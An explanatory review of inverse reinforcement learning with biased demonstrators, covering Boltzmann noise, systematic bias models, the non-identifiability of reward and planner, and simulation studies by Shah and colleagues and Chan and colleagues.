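# Testing bias-aware reward inference on simulated and real human demonstrators

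## What does it mean to infer a reward from a biased demonstrator?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what someone wants from what they did. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that scores states or actions by their worth, and searches for behaviour that earns a high score. IRL starts with the behaviour and searches for the reward function behind it. Economists have worked on nearly the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust (2026) survey the two fields together in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest application they know of fitted route preferences to 110 million Google Maps trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

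Inferring a reward function is worth the extra effort over copying the driver's behaviour because the reward function also applies on roads the driver has never taken, and because a machine that has it can do better than the driver. To do better, the machine must tell the driver's aims apart from the driver's mistakes.

The demonstrator is the person or simulated agent who supplies the record, and human demonstrators make systematic mistakes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects to need two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. The student misjudged the time and did not want to lose sleep over a deadline and then miss it. Most IRL methods treat such an error as random noise. Noise has no direction, so a noise model gives no way to tell whether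 the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Bias-aware methods include the systematic error in the model of the demonstrator, and their proponents expect this to improve the estimate of the reward.

### Rewards, planners and noise

The standard setting is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule T that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function r. Delay makes rewards count for less: every step of waiting multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the reward it brings at once plus the discounted value of what follows if the agent acts optimally from then on:

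Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a′ open there. This is the Bellman equation.

A planner p is a procedure that turns a reward function R into a policy π, a rule for what to do in each state, so p(R) = π. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) use the planner to represent all of a person's rationality and irrationality. A perfectly rational planner picks the action with the highest Q-value in every state. Standard IRL takes π from the data, assumes some p, and solves for R.

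Hardly any human record fits the perfectly rational planner, since people in the same situation do different things. The Boltzmann model allows for that by making better actions more probable:

P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, b))

The sum in the denominator runs over all available actions b. β is the rationality parameter. When it is zero, the demonstrator chooses at random, and as it grows, the choices approach the optimum. With β = 5 and two options whose values differ by 1, the odds of picking the better option are e⁵ to 1, or about 148 to 1. The demonstrator therefore makes a mistake less often when it would lose more value.

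The formula can describe an agent that makes no mistakes. Economists derive it for a fully rational agent whose tastes shift from moment to moment in ways the observer cannot see, while machine-learning researchers derive it for an agent that earns a bonus for keeping its choices random. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) proves that the two derivations give identical choice probabilities when their scales match, so observed states and actions cannot be used to tell them apart.

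A bias model is a planner with a specified systematic error. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) produce a family of bias models by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time.

| Part of the calculation | Change | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of the best action | A Boltzmann average replaces the maximum | Random noise |
| Transition probabilities | Raise each to a power n above 1 and rescale | Illusion of control: likely outcomes look more certain than they are |
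| Transition probabilities | Weight each outcome by how good it is | Optimism, or pessimism if the weights run the other way |
| Rewards | Compress large amounts and multiply losses by a factor c | Loss aversion, when c is large |
| Discounting | Lower γ, or stop counting after h steps | Myopia |
| Discounting | Discount steeply at first and gently later | Hyperbolic discounting |

Boltzmann noise is one member of this family, and it can occur together with systematic error. Shah and colleagues simulate agents that compute flawed values and then choose among them with Boltzmann noise. The comparison is therefore between planners with only noise and planners with a systematic error, whether or not they are also noisy.

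### A near reward and a far one

Suppose a demonstrator at a fork can take one path to an immediate reward of 1 or the other to a reward R five steps away. The observer knows that R is either 1 or 4 and considers both equally likely. The discount factor is 0.9. The demonstrator takes the immediate reward, and the observer has to decide what to infer about R from that choice.

Five steps of discounting shrink the far reward to 0.9⁵ · R, or 0.59 · R. From the fork it is worth 0.59 if R is 1 and 2.36 if R is 4. A Boltzmann observer with β = 5 computes how probable the near choice is in each case:

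- If R = 1: 1 / (1 + exp(5 × (0.59 − 1))) ≈ 0.886
- If R = 4: 1 / (1 + exp(5 × (2.36 − 1))) ≈ 0.0011

The two values of R were equally probable beforehand, so Bayes' rule gives R = 4 a probability of 0.0011 / (0.0011 + 0.886), or about 0.001. The observer is now nearly certain that the far reward is small.

If the demonstrator instead sees only three steps ahead, the far reward lies beyond that horizon and doesn't affect the choice, whether it is 1 or 4. The near choice is equally likely in both cases, so it carries no information about R, and an observer who knows the horizon leaves the probability at 0.5.

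The two observers can be compared by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that each gave to the truth, so lower is better. If R is 4, the observer with the correct bias model has a log loss of 0.69, the same as someone who never watched the demonstrator and kept the prior. The Boltzmann observer has a log loss of about 6.7, which is worse than if it had ignored the evidence. Chan and colleagues illustrate a similar case in a small grid world, where a demonstrator with a short horizon heads for the nearer reward because the other one is out of range, and they find the same ordering in simulation.

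If R is 1 instead, the Boltzmann observer is right and has a log loss of about 0.001, while the observer who models the short horizon still has 0.69. Averaged over the two cases, the log loss is about 3.35 for the Boltzmann observer and 0.69 for the other. The observer who models the short horizon does better here because it avoids a confident error, though it has learned nothing about R.

More data of the same kind increases the error. Each further visit to this fork multiplies the Boltzmann observer's odds against R = 4 by about 800, and if R is 4, the log loss after two visits is 13.4. A lower β reduces the error. With β = 1, the observer assigns R = 4 a probability of 0.25 after a single near choice, and the log loss is 1.37, still twice that of the prior.

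An observer who knows the horizon can also work out which choices would be informative. If the fork were three steps from the far reward, that reward would be within range, and its value from the fork would be 2.92 if R were 4 or 0.73 if R were 1. A short-sighted but otherwise accurate demonstrator would walk on in the first case and stop in the second, so a single choice would show which value R has.

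Assuming the wrong bias can also mislead an observer. If the demonstrator had in fact seen the whole road, an observer who assumed a three-step horizon would have discarded good evidence. The error can be more serious. Shah and colleagues point out that an observer who mistook the graduate student in their example for a hyperbolic discounter might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing for their own sake.

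### Why behaviour alone does not separate reward from bias

The observer at the fork had to know the demonstrator's horizon beforehand, because the near choice fits both a far-sighted demonstrator with R = 1 and a short-sighted one with R = 4. Enough further observation would tell such pairs apart in some cases, but Armstrong and Mindermann prove in a 2018 NeurIPS paper that it does not in general.

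They assume the observer knows the demonstrator's policy perfectly, so further watching would add nothing. They prove that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The proof takes p to be the planner that outputs π regardless of the reward it receives. Behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward function unless the observer assumes some restriction on the planner.

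An agent that perfectly maximises r acts the same way in every state of every environment as an agent that perfectly minimises −r, because the action with the largest total of r also has the smallest total of −r. This pair is harder to dismiss as a trick than a planner that ignores its reward. At the fork with R = 1, the maximiser compares 1 with 0.59 and the minimiser compares −1 with −0.59, so both take the near reward. A machine that inferred the minimiser and then tried to maximise the inferred reward would pursue −r, the worst possible goal for the person it had watched. The same problem arises with a biased planner, because reversing the signs of both planner and reward never changes the behaviour.

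When many hypotheses fit the data, the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test this remedy with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Reversing two signs takes little code, so the opposite pair is about as simple as the true one. Other unhelpful pairs are close to the simplest possible, such as a planner that maximizes only the next reward combined with a reward function that assigns 1 to whatever the person does. Counting running time as well as program length does not remove the problem.

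The weaker part of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is their conjecture that a realistic account of a person is much longer than these degenerate pairs, since it must specify the strength of every bias in every situation. They support this with examples, but concede that complexity depends on the programming language and that an artificial language could make the realistic account the shortest of all. The sign reversal does not depend on the conjecture. Even if the realistic pair were the simplest, its opposite would be nearly as simple in any language where negation adds little code. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post on the result, adds that two theories that make identical predictions keep the same relative probability whatever data arrive.

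A different, older ambiguity remains even when the observer knows the planner exactly. If the far road allows no turning back, a reward of 4 on arrival and a reward of 2.36 for the first step onto the road lead to the same choices at the fork. These rewards differ only by potential shaping, which moves reward between earlier and later steps without changing what is optimal. For a Boltzmann-type demonstrator with fixed transition rules, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) establishes that rewards are identifiable only up to such shaping, apart from changes in situations that never occur.

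Rewards that differ only by shaping can lead to different behaviour when the environment changes. If the road grows to fifteen steps, a reward of 4 on arrival is worth only 0.82 at the fork, so a rational demonstrator stays. With a reward of 2.36 for the first step, the demonstrator still takes the road. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof that behaviour in two environments with sufficiently different transition rules determines the reward up to a constant. Changing the environment does not, however, distinguish a demonstrator who maximises r from one who minimises −r.

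### Assumptions that break the tie

Any method for recovering a reward from biased behaviour must add assumptions that the behaviour does not contain. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Shah and colleagues state three of them precisely enough to build algorithms on.

One common assumption is that the demonstrator plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments. This rules out explanations that rely on a different bias for each task, and it lets an observer pool many tasks to estimate one planner. The assumption is not enough on its own to identify the reward, because an agent that perfectly minimises −r also plans in the same way everywhere. Shah and colleagues call the assumption strong, because people may well use different rules of thumb for different kinds of task.

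**Near-optimality** assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal for the true reward. This assumption rules out the minimiser and remains in common use. For example, *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) infers rewards from players' strategies by assuming the players are approximately optimal. But the standard is not well settled, since *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) found no unified definition of a rational agent in the field. Near-optimality also favours the wrong answer at the fork when R is 4. A short-sighted demonstrator who takes 1 when 2.36 was available has collected 42% of the attainable value, so an observer who expects near-optimal behaviour will prefer the explanation that R is 1.

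If the observer knows what the demonstrator wanted in a few tasks, it can learn the planner from those tasks and apply it to others. Suppose the observer knew that R was 4 at one fork and still saw the demonstrator take the near reward. With β = 5 in both models, that single choice would favour a three-step horizon over full foresight by about 900 to 1. The observer could then use the same horizon at forks where R is unknown, provided that the planner stays the same. Economists also use this approach. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis servers that took the reward as given (1 for winning the game, 0 for losing it) and recovered the servers' beliefs about where to serve. This works in tennis because the rules define the reward, but few everyday decisions have a reward specified in advance.

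Another possible way to identify the reward is to look inside the demonstrator. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet at poker. She might call because she wants money and judges from the cards that she will probably win, or because she wants to flatter her opponent by losing and judges from his confident manner that she will lose. If Alice were a program, her code might show whether she uses the cards or the opponent's manner, and so which reward she has. But we would need to be confident that the variables in the code mean what their names suggest, and nobody has such code for a human brain.

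### Three claims in one

The claim that bias models beat Boltzmann noise can mean three different things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

The weakest claim is that bias models predict behaviour better. To test it, a researcher needs only records of behaviour, with some held out from fitting. The test applies to people as easily as to simulated agents because it doesn't require knowing the true reward.

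Good prediction does not establish the stronger claim that bias models recover the reward better. Rawat and Rust give an extreme case in which the reward of each action equals the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator takes it. The Boltzmann model then reproduces the behaviour perfectly, but the reward is generally wrong. The fork is a milder case. With β = 5, a far-sighted planner with R = 1 makes the near choice 89% of the time, and a three-step planner with R = 4 makes it 99% of the time. Either model would do reasonably well in a test on further visits, but their values for the far reward differ by a factor of four. In Shah and colleagues' simulations, too, the version of their method that best predicted moves on new maps recovered almost none of the reward.

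The strongest claim is that the better recovery holds for real people. Shah and colleagues and Chan and colleagues both worked with simulated demonstrators, whose rewards and biases they knew because they had set them. Chan and colleagues explain that they did not use human subjects because people show a mixture of biases, some of them undiscovered, and an experimenter cannot choose which ones a subject will have. The experimenter also cannot look up a subject's true reward. Asking subjects for it does not solve the problem, because their answers may be biased in the same ways as their behaviour, and an experimenter with a mistaken theory of those biases would have no way of noticing.

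## What have simulated demonstrators with built-in biases shown?

In 2019, Shah and colleagues at Berkeley used simulated demonstrators to test whether a neural network could learn an unknown bias well enough to improve reward inference. Chan and colleagues, an overlapping Berkeley team, used them in 2021 to study how much an observer would gain from knowing the bias exactly.

### Building the bias into the planner

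A simulated demonstrator without a bias usually plans by value iteration. It gives every state s a value V(s), starting at zero, and updates all the values again and again until they stop changing:

V(s) ← max over a of Σ T(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

This procedure applies the Bellman equation, with a reward that may also depend on the next state s′. To inject a bias, the experimenter changes only one term. The demonstrator then chooses well according to its own values, but those values are wrong in a consistent direction.

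For myopia, Chan and colleagues either lower γ or stop after h updates. For the illusion of control, the demonstrator plans with these transition probabilities:

Tₙ(s′ | s, a) = T(s′ | s, a)ⁿ / Σ T(s″ | s, a)ⁿ

On slippery ice in the gridworld, a step goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slides to each side with probability 0.1. A demonstrator with n = 2 overestimates its control, putting the probability of going the intended way at 0.97. With n = 0.1, the estimate falls to 0.38 and the bias reverses, so the demonstrator believes its actions hardly matter.

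Optimism also changes the transition probabilities, but it weights each outcome by how good it is:

T_ω(s′ | s, a) ∝ T(s′ | s, a) · exp(ω · [r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)])

A demonstrator is optimistic when ω is positive and pessimistic when ω is negative. In a fair coin toss between outcomes worth 1 and 0, a demonstrator with ω = 3.16 expects to win 96% of the time.

The other terms allow similar changes. A loss-averse demonstrator values a gain of r at log(1 + r) and a loss of the same size at −c · log(1 + r). A demonstrator who judges an experience by its best moment uses the larger of the immediate reward and a blend of that reward with the future value. An unbiased demonstrator would add the immediate reward and the discounted future value.

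Hyperbolic discounting is harder to pin down. Chan and colleagues use this update:

V(s) ← max over a of Σ T(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + V(s′)] / [1 + k V(s′)]

Suppose a single reward R lies at the end of an otherwise empty road. One step before the end, its value V is R, and d steps earlier the update makes it R / (1 + kRd), which is a hyperbola. But each step back adds the same amount k to 1/V, whatever the reward. A demonstrator that prefers one of two such rewards from far away therefore still prefers it close up, so the preference reversal that hyperbolic discounting is known for never happens on such a road.

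Shah and colleagues follow an older definition of hyperbolic discounting, under which a demonstrator's preference can reverse as rewards get closer. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) multiplies a reward at delay d by 1/(1 + kd). With k = 1 per day, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the demonstrator takes the $100. Thirty days earlier, the same two sums were worth 3.23 and 3.44, so it preferred the $110.

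This definition leaves open what the demonstrator expects of its later self. A naive demonstrator expects to keep today's ranking, and a sophisticated one foresees the change. Evans and colleagues write the expected utility of an action as

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

The naive demonstrator predicts its next action a′ as if it will still be evaluating rewards from delay d + 1. The sophisticated one predicts a′ at delay 0, the delay it will actually use when it chooses. In one example, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop and gives in to temptation. Beth has similar preferences but foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

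*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) adds a third planner, the resolute demonstrator, who keeps the preferences it had at the start. It also proves that resolute, naive and sophisticated policies all coincide with the optimal one when discounting is exponential (the ordinary discounting by γ). They can differ under hyperbolic discounting, so "hyperbolic discounter" can mean any of the three, and an experimenter who simulates one chooses which kind of inconsistency the observer will face.

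Evans and colleagues also used their bias model to infer preferences from behaviour. Given three episodes in which an agent ate donuts twice and went to the café once, the model assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and attributed the café visit to noise. The researchers also showed 120 subjects episodes that suggested a preference for the café, then asked them to rate explanations for paths like Alice's and Beth's. The subjects gave the highest ratings to yielding to temptation and avoiding it. This is evidence that the model's inferences resemble people's. However, people could make the same mistakes as the model, so a simulation with a known reward gives a stronger test.

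### Learning an unknown bias from 8,000 policies

Shah and colleagues ran their test in random mazes of 14 by 14 squares, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. A move could slip sideways. They built an optimal demonstrator and five biased ones: naive, sophisticated, myopic, overconfident and underconfident. The overconfident demonstrator overestimates the chance of a move's most likely outcome, so it cuts close to penalty squares, while the underconfident one takes long detours around them. Each of the six also had a version with Boltzmann noise, for twelve in all. The observer received 8,000 policies from a demonstrator. A policy gives a move for every square of a maze, so this is far more evidence than 8,000 walks through one.

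The observer modelled the demonstrator's planner with a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate value iteration. The network takes a maze and a reward function and returns a policy. One layer combines the values of neighbouring squares, as the sum over next states does in value iteration, and another keeps the largest result, as the maximum over actions does. The weights on the neighbours are learned, so training can move the network from an optimal planner towards a biased one. To match the demonstrator's policies, gradient descent can adjust the planner with the rewards fixed, the rewards with the planner fixed, or both.

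Algorithm 1 trains the planner on 7,000 policies whose reward functions the observer already knows, then freezes it and infers the rewards behind the remaining 1,000 policies. Known rewards on that scale would be hard to get from people. In a podcast interview with Shah, Filan (2020) suggested that experimenters could get some of these by paying subjects in lottery tickets, because two tickets are worth exactly twice as much as one to anyone who maximises expected utility. That argument assumes that the subjects weigh probabilities correctly, which an overconfident person does not.

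Algorithm 2 assumes that the demonstrator is near-optimal instead of requiring known rewards. It first trains the planner to imitate 7,000 simulated policies of an optimal agent. It then uses that planner to make an initial estimate of the rewards, and adjusts the planner and rewards together to fit all 8,000 observed policies.

For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained the same network to imitate either an optimal agent or a Boltzmann agent, then held it fixed as the planner while inferring rewards. Because the network is the same, any difference in results comes from the assumption about the demonstrator. The score is the true reward that an optimal planner collects when it optimizes the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. Shah told Filan that a random guess would score roughly zero, because the mazes' rewards and penalties are about symmetric.

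The first column below gives the averages that Shah and colleagues published, and the other two split their twelve demonstrators by noise.

| Observer's method | All 12 demonstrators | 6 without noise | 6 with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume an optimal demonstrator | 67.0 | 86.6 | 47.4 |
| Assume a Boltzmann demonstrator | 79.7 | 74.6 | 84.8 |
| Algorithm 1 (some rewards known) | 89.5 | 86.6 | 92.5 |
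| Algorithm 2 (joint training from an optimal start) | 86.4 | 87.0 | 85.8 |

Both learning methods beat both fixed assumptions on average, as Shah and colleagues had predicted. But a learned planner can pick up both the demonstrator's bias and the amount of noise, and the averages don't separate the two. Among demonstrators without noise, Algorithm 1 does no better than assuming optimality. It beats the Boltzmann assumption there by 12 points, but it also beats it by 13 points on the optimal demonstrator, who has no bias to learn. Most of the 12-point gain must therefore come from learning that the demonstrator is not noisy.

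The noisy demonstrators give a cleaner test because the Boltzmann assumption models their noise correctly and gets only the bias wrong. The large gains came from Algorithm 1, which was given seven-eighths of the rewards. It scored 98.5% on the noisy naive hyperbolic discounter and 98.8% on the sophisticated one, the study's best results for learning a bias, while the Boltzmann assumption scored 77.3% and 74.5%. Algorithm 2 scored 75.8% and 77.0%, about the same as assuming Boltzmann. On the other noisy demonstrators, Algorithm 1 beat the Boltzmann assumption by about 5 points for the myopic one, matched it for the underconfident one, and did 5 points worse for the overconfident one.

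Algorithm 2 also depends heavily on its optimal starting point. Without it, joint training recovered 2.6% of the maximum reward, and a variant that alternated between training the planner and the rewards got −3.9%. This is a practical example of the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann proved. Joint training scored the same 2.6% on all twelve demonstrators, as one would expect if the inferred reward were unrelated to the behaviour.

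Filan pointed out that a starting point is an odd way to express a belief about the demonstrator, since its influence depends on the length of training and the step size. A penalty for moving away from an optimal planner would be easier to control. Shah agreed that this seemed better and said he had used the first approach he thought of.

### The exact planner and the mixed verdict

Shah and colleagues called their findings mixed because learned planners did worse than an exact planner when inferring the optimal demonstrator's rewards. The exact planner, a smoothed, differentiable form of value iteration, recovered 98.1% of the maximum reward, while Algorithm 1 recovered 86.9%. Their text gives 86.2% for Algorithm 2, but in their table that number belongs to the variant that alternates between planner and rewards. The figure for joint training, which they define as Algorithm 2 and which the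 averages above also use, is 88.5%. With either figure, approximating the planner with a network reduced the recovered reward by about 10 points or more. They concluded that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias, and recommended a middle ground between learned planners and known biases.

Part of the loss may come from running the network for only 10 rounds of updates, too few for a reward many steps away in a 14-by-14 maze to affect its plan. Shah told Filan that such a network can express optimal planning only if its horizon is long enough, and that he thought his was too short. To see why the network learned poorly, he had also worked out the right weights by hand, and found that it needed another layer to represent the reward. Adding that layer improved the results a good deal.

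The exact planner assumes a demonstrator who makes no mistakes, and it recovered only 8.7% on the noisy version of the same unbiased demonstrator. Its average over all twelve demonstrators was 71.9%, lower than that of the network that assumed Boltzmann noise. The conclusion that the loss from approximation outweighs the gain from learning the bias therefore holds for demonstrators without noise, but people make mistakes.

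In these mazes, four of the five biases left a bias model almost nothing to correct when the demonstrators were noise-free. The exact planner, which had no bias built in, still recovered 96.1% of the reward from the naive discounter, 96.7% from the sophisticated one, 97.5% from the overconfident demonstrator and 98.9% from the underconfident one. Only the myopic demonstrator lowered the figure noticeably, to 87.5%. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality works well on noise-free behaviour because a demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square reveals where it is, and going there and staying is nearly optimal. A wrong model of the route therefore does little harm if the destination is right.

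The study did not include an exact planner with the right bias built in, so it could not measure the most that bias modelling could achieve. Chan and colleagues set out to measure this upper limit.

### What an observer can learn from a known bias

The first experiments used 20 small random decision problems. Each had 10 states and two actions, and each action led to one of two randomly chosen next states. Three states carried a reward, each with four possible sizes, which makes 64 possible reward functions. With so few candidates, the observer could apply Bayes' rule exactly to a record of 3, 15 or 30 steps. The measure was log loss, which is ln 64, or 4.16, for an observer who keeps the uniform prior.

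Chan and colleagues found that every type of bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which an observer with the correct model learned more than from a rational demonstrator, given enough data. They had expected perfectly rational behaviour to be the most informative. At 30 steps, the most informative bias was optimism with ω = 3.16, followed by the control bias with n = 0.1 and Boltzmann noise with β = 10. Many other strengths made inference worse, especially extreme ones. The statistical test compared only the best strength of each type, chosen from the same data, so it supports the claim that a bias *can* help but doesn't show how often it does.

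This happens because a rational demonstrator may do the same thing under many different rewards. When the observer's model is correct, the average log loss equals the prior uncertainty about the reward minus the mutual information between reward and behaviour, which is how much watching the behaviour reduces that uncertainty. A planner that behaves differently for each reward function has high mutual information, even if its behaviour is poor.

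Chan and colleagues prove that the difference can be arbitrarily large. Their example has one state and two actions. The first action gives a reward of θ, a positive whole number, and the second gives none. A rational demonstrator always takes the first, so its choices give no information about θ. A Boltzmann demonstrator takes it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βθ)), which differs for every θ. With β = 1, that is 73% for θ = 1 and 88% for θ = 2, and an observer could tell these apart after a modest number of choices. With β = 10, the demonstrator errs about once in 22,000 choices if θ = 1 and once in 485 million if θ = 2. Chan and colleagues assume that the observer knows these probabilities, which no realistic record of choices would reveal.

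Their gridworld is a more natural case, a 5-by-5 sheet of ice with holes that subtract 10 points and two reward squares worth between 0 and 4 each. A rational demonstrator always detours around the hole to the larger reward, whether the smaller one is worth 1 or 0. A demonstrator who plans only five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward if it is worth anything. In some places a rational demonstrator backs away from a hole whichever reward is larger, but an optimist risks walking past it to reach the larger reward. In both examples the mistake depends on the reward, so an observer who understands the mistake can infer the reward from it. At the fork in the previous section, a short horizon instead hid the far reward, so whether a bias helps the observer depends on the layout as well as on the bias.

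The last setting was a simulated motorway merge. The demonstrator tries to move into the right-hand lane between two slower cars while keeping up its speed. It plans 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. The observer knows this planning horizon. The Bayesian test used four possible reward functions that differed only in the weight on speed, so the prior has a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386. A second method, continuous inverse optimal control, searches for the single best-fitting set of weights. Cosine similarity is 1 when the inferred weights point in the same direction as the true ones, and return is 1 when a car that follows the inferred weights drives optimally.

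| Planning horizon | Log loss | Information gained | Cosine similarity | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 0.696 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 0.562 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 0.004 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The observer learned most from the most short-sighted driver and almost nothing from the one who planned furthest ahead. Chan and colleagues explain that with a horizon of 7, the driver merged in a similar way under all four rewards. With a horizon of 3 or 5, drivers who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake the car in front, while the others merged.

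The log losses fit that description. If the behaviour sorts four equally likely rewards into two pairs, the remaining log loss is ln 2, or 0.693. If it separates one reward from the other three, the average is ¾ · ln 3, or 0.824. Those are almost exactly the values for horizons 3 and 5. The gain in the Bayesian test thus seems to come from one yes-or-no fact, whether the car leaves the road. It varies with the horizon because different weights on speed trigger that manoeuvre at different horizons.

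Some further choices in the study favour a clean result. The simulated drivers plan without noise, so the study uses an invented formula for how probable a trajectory is under each reward. It tests the second method on only one reward setting, and starts the search at the true weights to keep it from getting stuck. A cosine similarity of 0.999 from that start is weak evidence that the method would find the weights on its own. The low similarity at horizon 7 is more informative, because the search started at the right answer and moved away from it.

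### Assuming noise when the error is systematic

Chan and colleagues also repeated the inference with an observer who assumed that every demonstrator was Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. In the random problems, this assumption worsened inference by much more than the difference between any two correctly modelled biases, and it could leave the observer worse off than keeping the prior. It also did great harm in the merging task. An observer with a slightly wrong bias model often did better than one who assumed Boltzmann noise.

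Log loss has no upper limit, and β = 10 produces very confident posteriors. At the fork in the previous section, the Boltzmann observer with β = 5 had a log loss of 6.7 when the far reward was actually 4. With β = 10, the same choice gives a log loss of 13.6. The log loss of a prior over 64 rewards is never more than 4.16, so fairly few of these confident errors are enough to push the observer's average above the prior's.

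In the 2019 experiments the Boltzmann assumption looked much less harmful. An observer using it still earned about 75% of the maximum reward with noise-free demonstrators and 85% with noisy ones. The scoring explains some of the contrast, since an observer can be badly wrong about the size of several rewards and still send the planner to the best square. The noise level probably matters too. Shah and colleagues used the Boltzmann formula without a multiplier, which is equivalent to β = 1, but β cannot be compared directly between the two settings because their rewards differ in size.

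By the time he spoke to Filan, Shah had come to defend the Boltzmann model, with reservations. He said a model of a demonstrator should give every action a decent probability and better actions a higher one, as the Boltzmann model does. He still expected it to need more data than a correct bias model, and to infer the wrong reward when mistakes are systematic. The model treats mistakes as random, so when a person makes the same mistake every time, the observer is more likely to conclude that the person likes the result. A Boltzmann model with β = 10 meets the first of Shah's two requirements poorly wherever values differ by 1 or more, because it gives the worse action a probability below 1 in 22,000. Its failure in the random problems is good evidence against fixing β that high, but weaker evidence against Boltzmann noise in general.

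### Testing a method on data from its own model

Scientists who reconstruct hidden objects from indirect measurements, such as a flaw in metal from the way it scatters sound, often test their methods on synthetic data. They call it an "inverse crime" to make the test too easy by using the same theoretical ingredients, or nearly the same, both to produce the data and to invert them (Wirgin, 2004, *The inverse crime*). Wirgin takes the term from Colton and Kress, who warned in a textbook that this leads to "trivial inversion".

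Whenever the observer has the correct bias model, Chan and colleagues deliberately commit the inverse crime, using the same planner to generate the behaviour and to interpret it. The observer's prior also matches the distribution they drew the rewards from. Then no other observer can have a lower average log loss, and the correct model can never do worse on average than the prior. Both results follow from the mathematics of log loss and hold for any bias, so it was certain before any simulation that the correct model would beat the Boltzmann model. The simulations were needed to show how large the gap was, whether the Boltzmann observer would do worse than the prior, and which biases make behaviour more informative.

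The design of Shah and colleagues is less vulnerable to this problem because exact value iteration produced the behaviour and a neural network interpreted it. That mismatch caused the drop from 98.1% to below 90%. But their demonstrators were built to satisfy the assumption that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, since each ran one program on all 8,000 mazes.

Wirgin thinks the inverse crime, testing a method on data generated by the same model it uses for inference, can be useful. In his example, an observer infers a mirror's position from a reflected wave of a single frequency. Even when the same equation generates and inverts the data, infinitely many positions fit, spaced half a wavelength apart. A second frequency rules out the false ones. A test on matching data can thus expose an ambiguity that no improvement in the model would remove, and suggest which further measurement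 would help. Two of the simulation results are of this kind. When the driver planned 7 steps ahead, an observer with the right model still could not tell the four rewards apart. When Shah and colleagues removed the optimal starting point, their method did not recover the reward even with plentiful data from a perfectly consistent demonstrator. Neither failure gives any reason to expect better results from human data, which will fit the model less well.

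Wirgin also works through a mismatch in which the true relation between parameter and data is quadratic but the observer assumes it is linear. The observer gets exactly one answer, and its relative error grows with the neglected quadratic term. The observer cannot detect this error from the uniqueness of the answer. Similarly, the Boltzmann observer at the fork is nearly certain of a reward that is not there.

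Other fields treat the matching test as a first step. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, a review of methods for imaging the electrical conductivity inside a body from surface measurements, recommends it for diagnosing faults in a program. The next step is to simulate the data with an independent model, or at least one with a much finer mesh. *AdjointFlow* (2026) follows the same practice for a neural method in wave imaging, where one task uses training data from an eighth-order numerical solver and test data from fourth- and sixth-order solvers. These changes alter the accuracy of the calculation but not the physics, which makes sense when the governing equation is not in doubt. Human planning has no agreed equation, so an equivalent test would have to vary the planner itself.

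### Parameter recovery and model recovery

Psychologists who fit models of choice to people routinely run the matching test, which is called parameter recovery. They simulate choices from a model with known parameters, fit the same model to those choices, and compare the fitted values with the true ones. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, ask researchers to do this before they interpret any fitted value. They call success in this test a "best-case scenario", since the process behind real behaviour is likely to be much more complex than any model.

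Their example is a learner who chooses 1,000 times between two slot machines. The model has a learning rate and a rationality parameter β like the one in the Boltzmann model. They simulated and refitted it 1,000 times. Refitting recovered β well when its true value was between about 1 and 10. Outside that range, estimates of both β and the learning rate were worse. A very high β is hard to estimate because learners with very high values behave almost identically.

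Model recovery applies the same idea to the choice between models. The researcher simulates data from each candidate, fits every candidate to every data set, and counts how often the model that generated the data also fits it best. Wilson and Collins did this with five models of the slot-machine task. When the simulated learners were noisy, three of the five were hard to tell apart, and the most complex one fit best on only 30% of the data sets it had generated. With less noise, the models were much easier to tell apart. The procedure compares only the candidates the researcher included, so it cannot identify a bias that none of them describes.

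One of their simulations is closely related to the dispute over Boltzmann noise. They gave the learner a constant preference for the left-hand machine, which was not itself of interest, and fitted the data with and without a term for it. Leaving the term out made the estimates of both the learning rate and β much worse, because the model had to treat a systematic preference as noise. Including it improved every estimate. As in the work of Chan and colleagues, the experimenters knew which term was missing because they had built the bias into the simulation.

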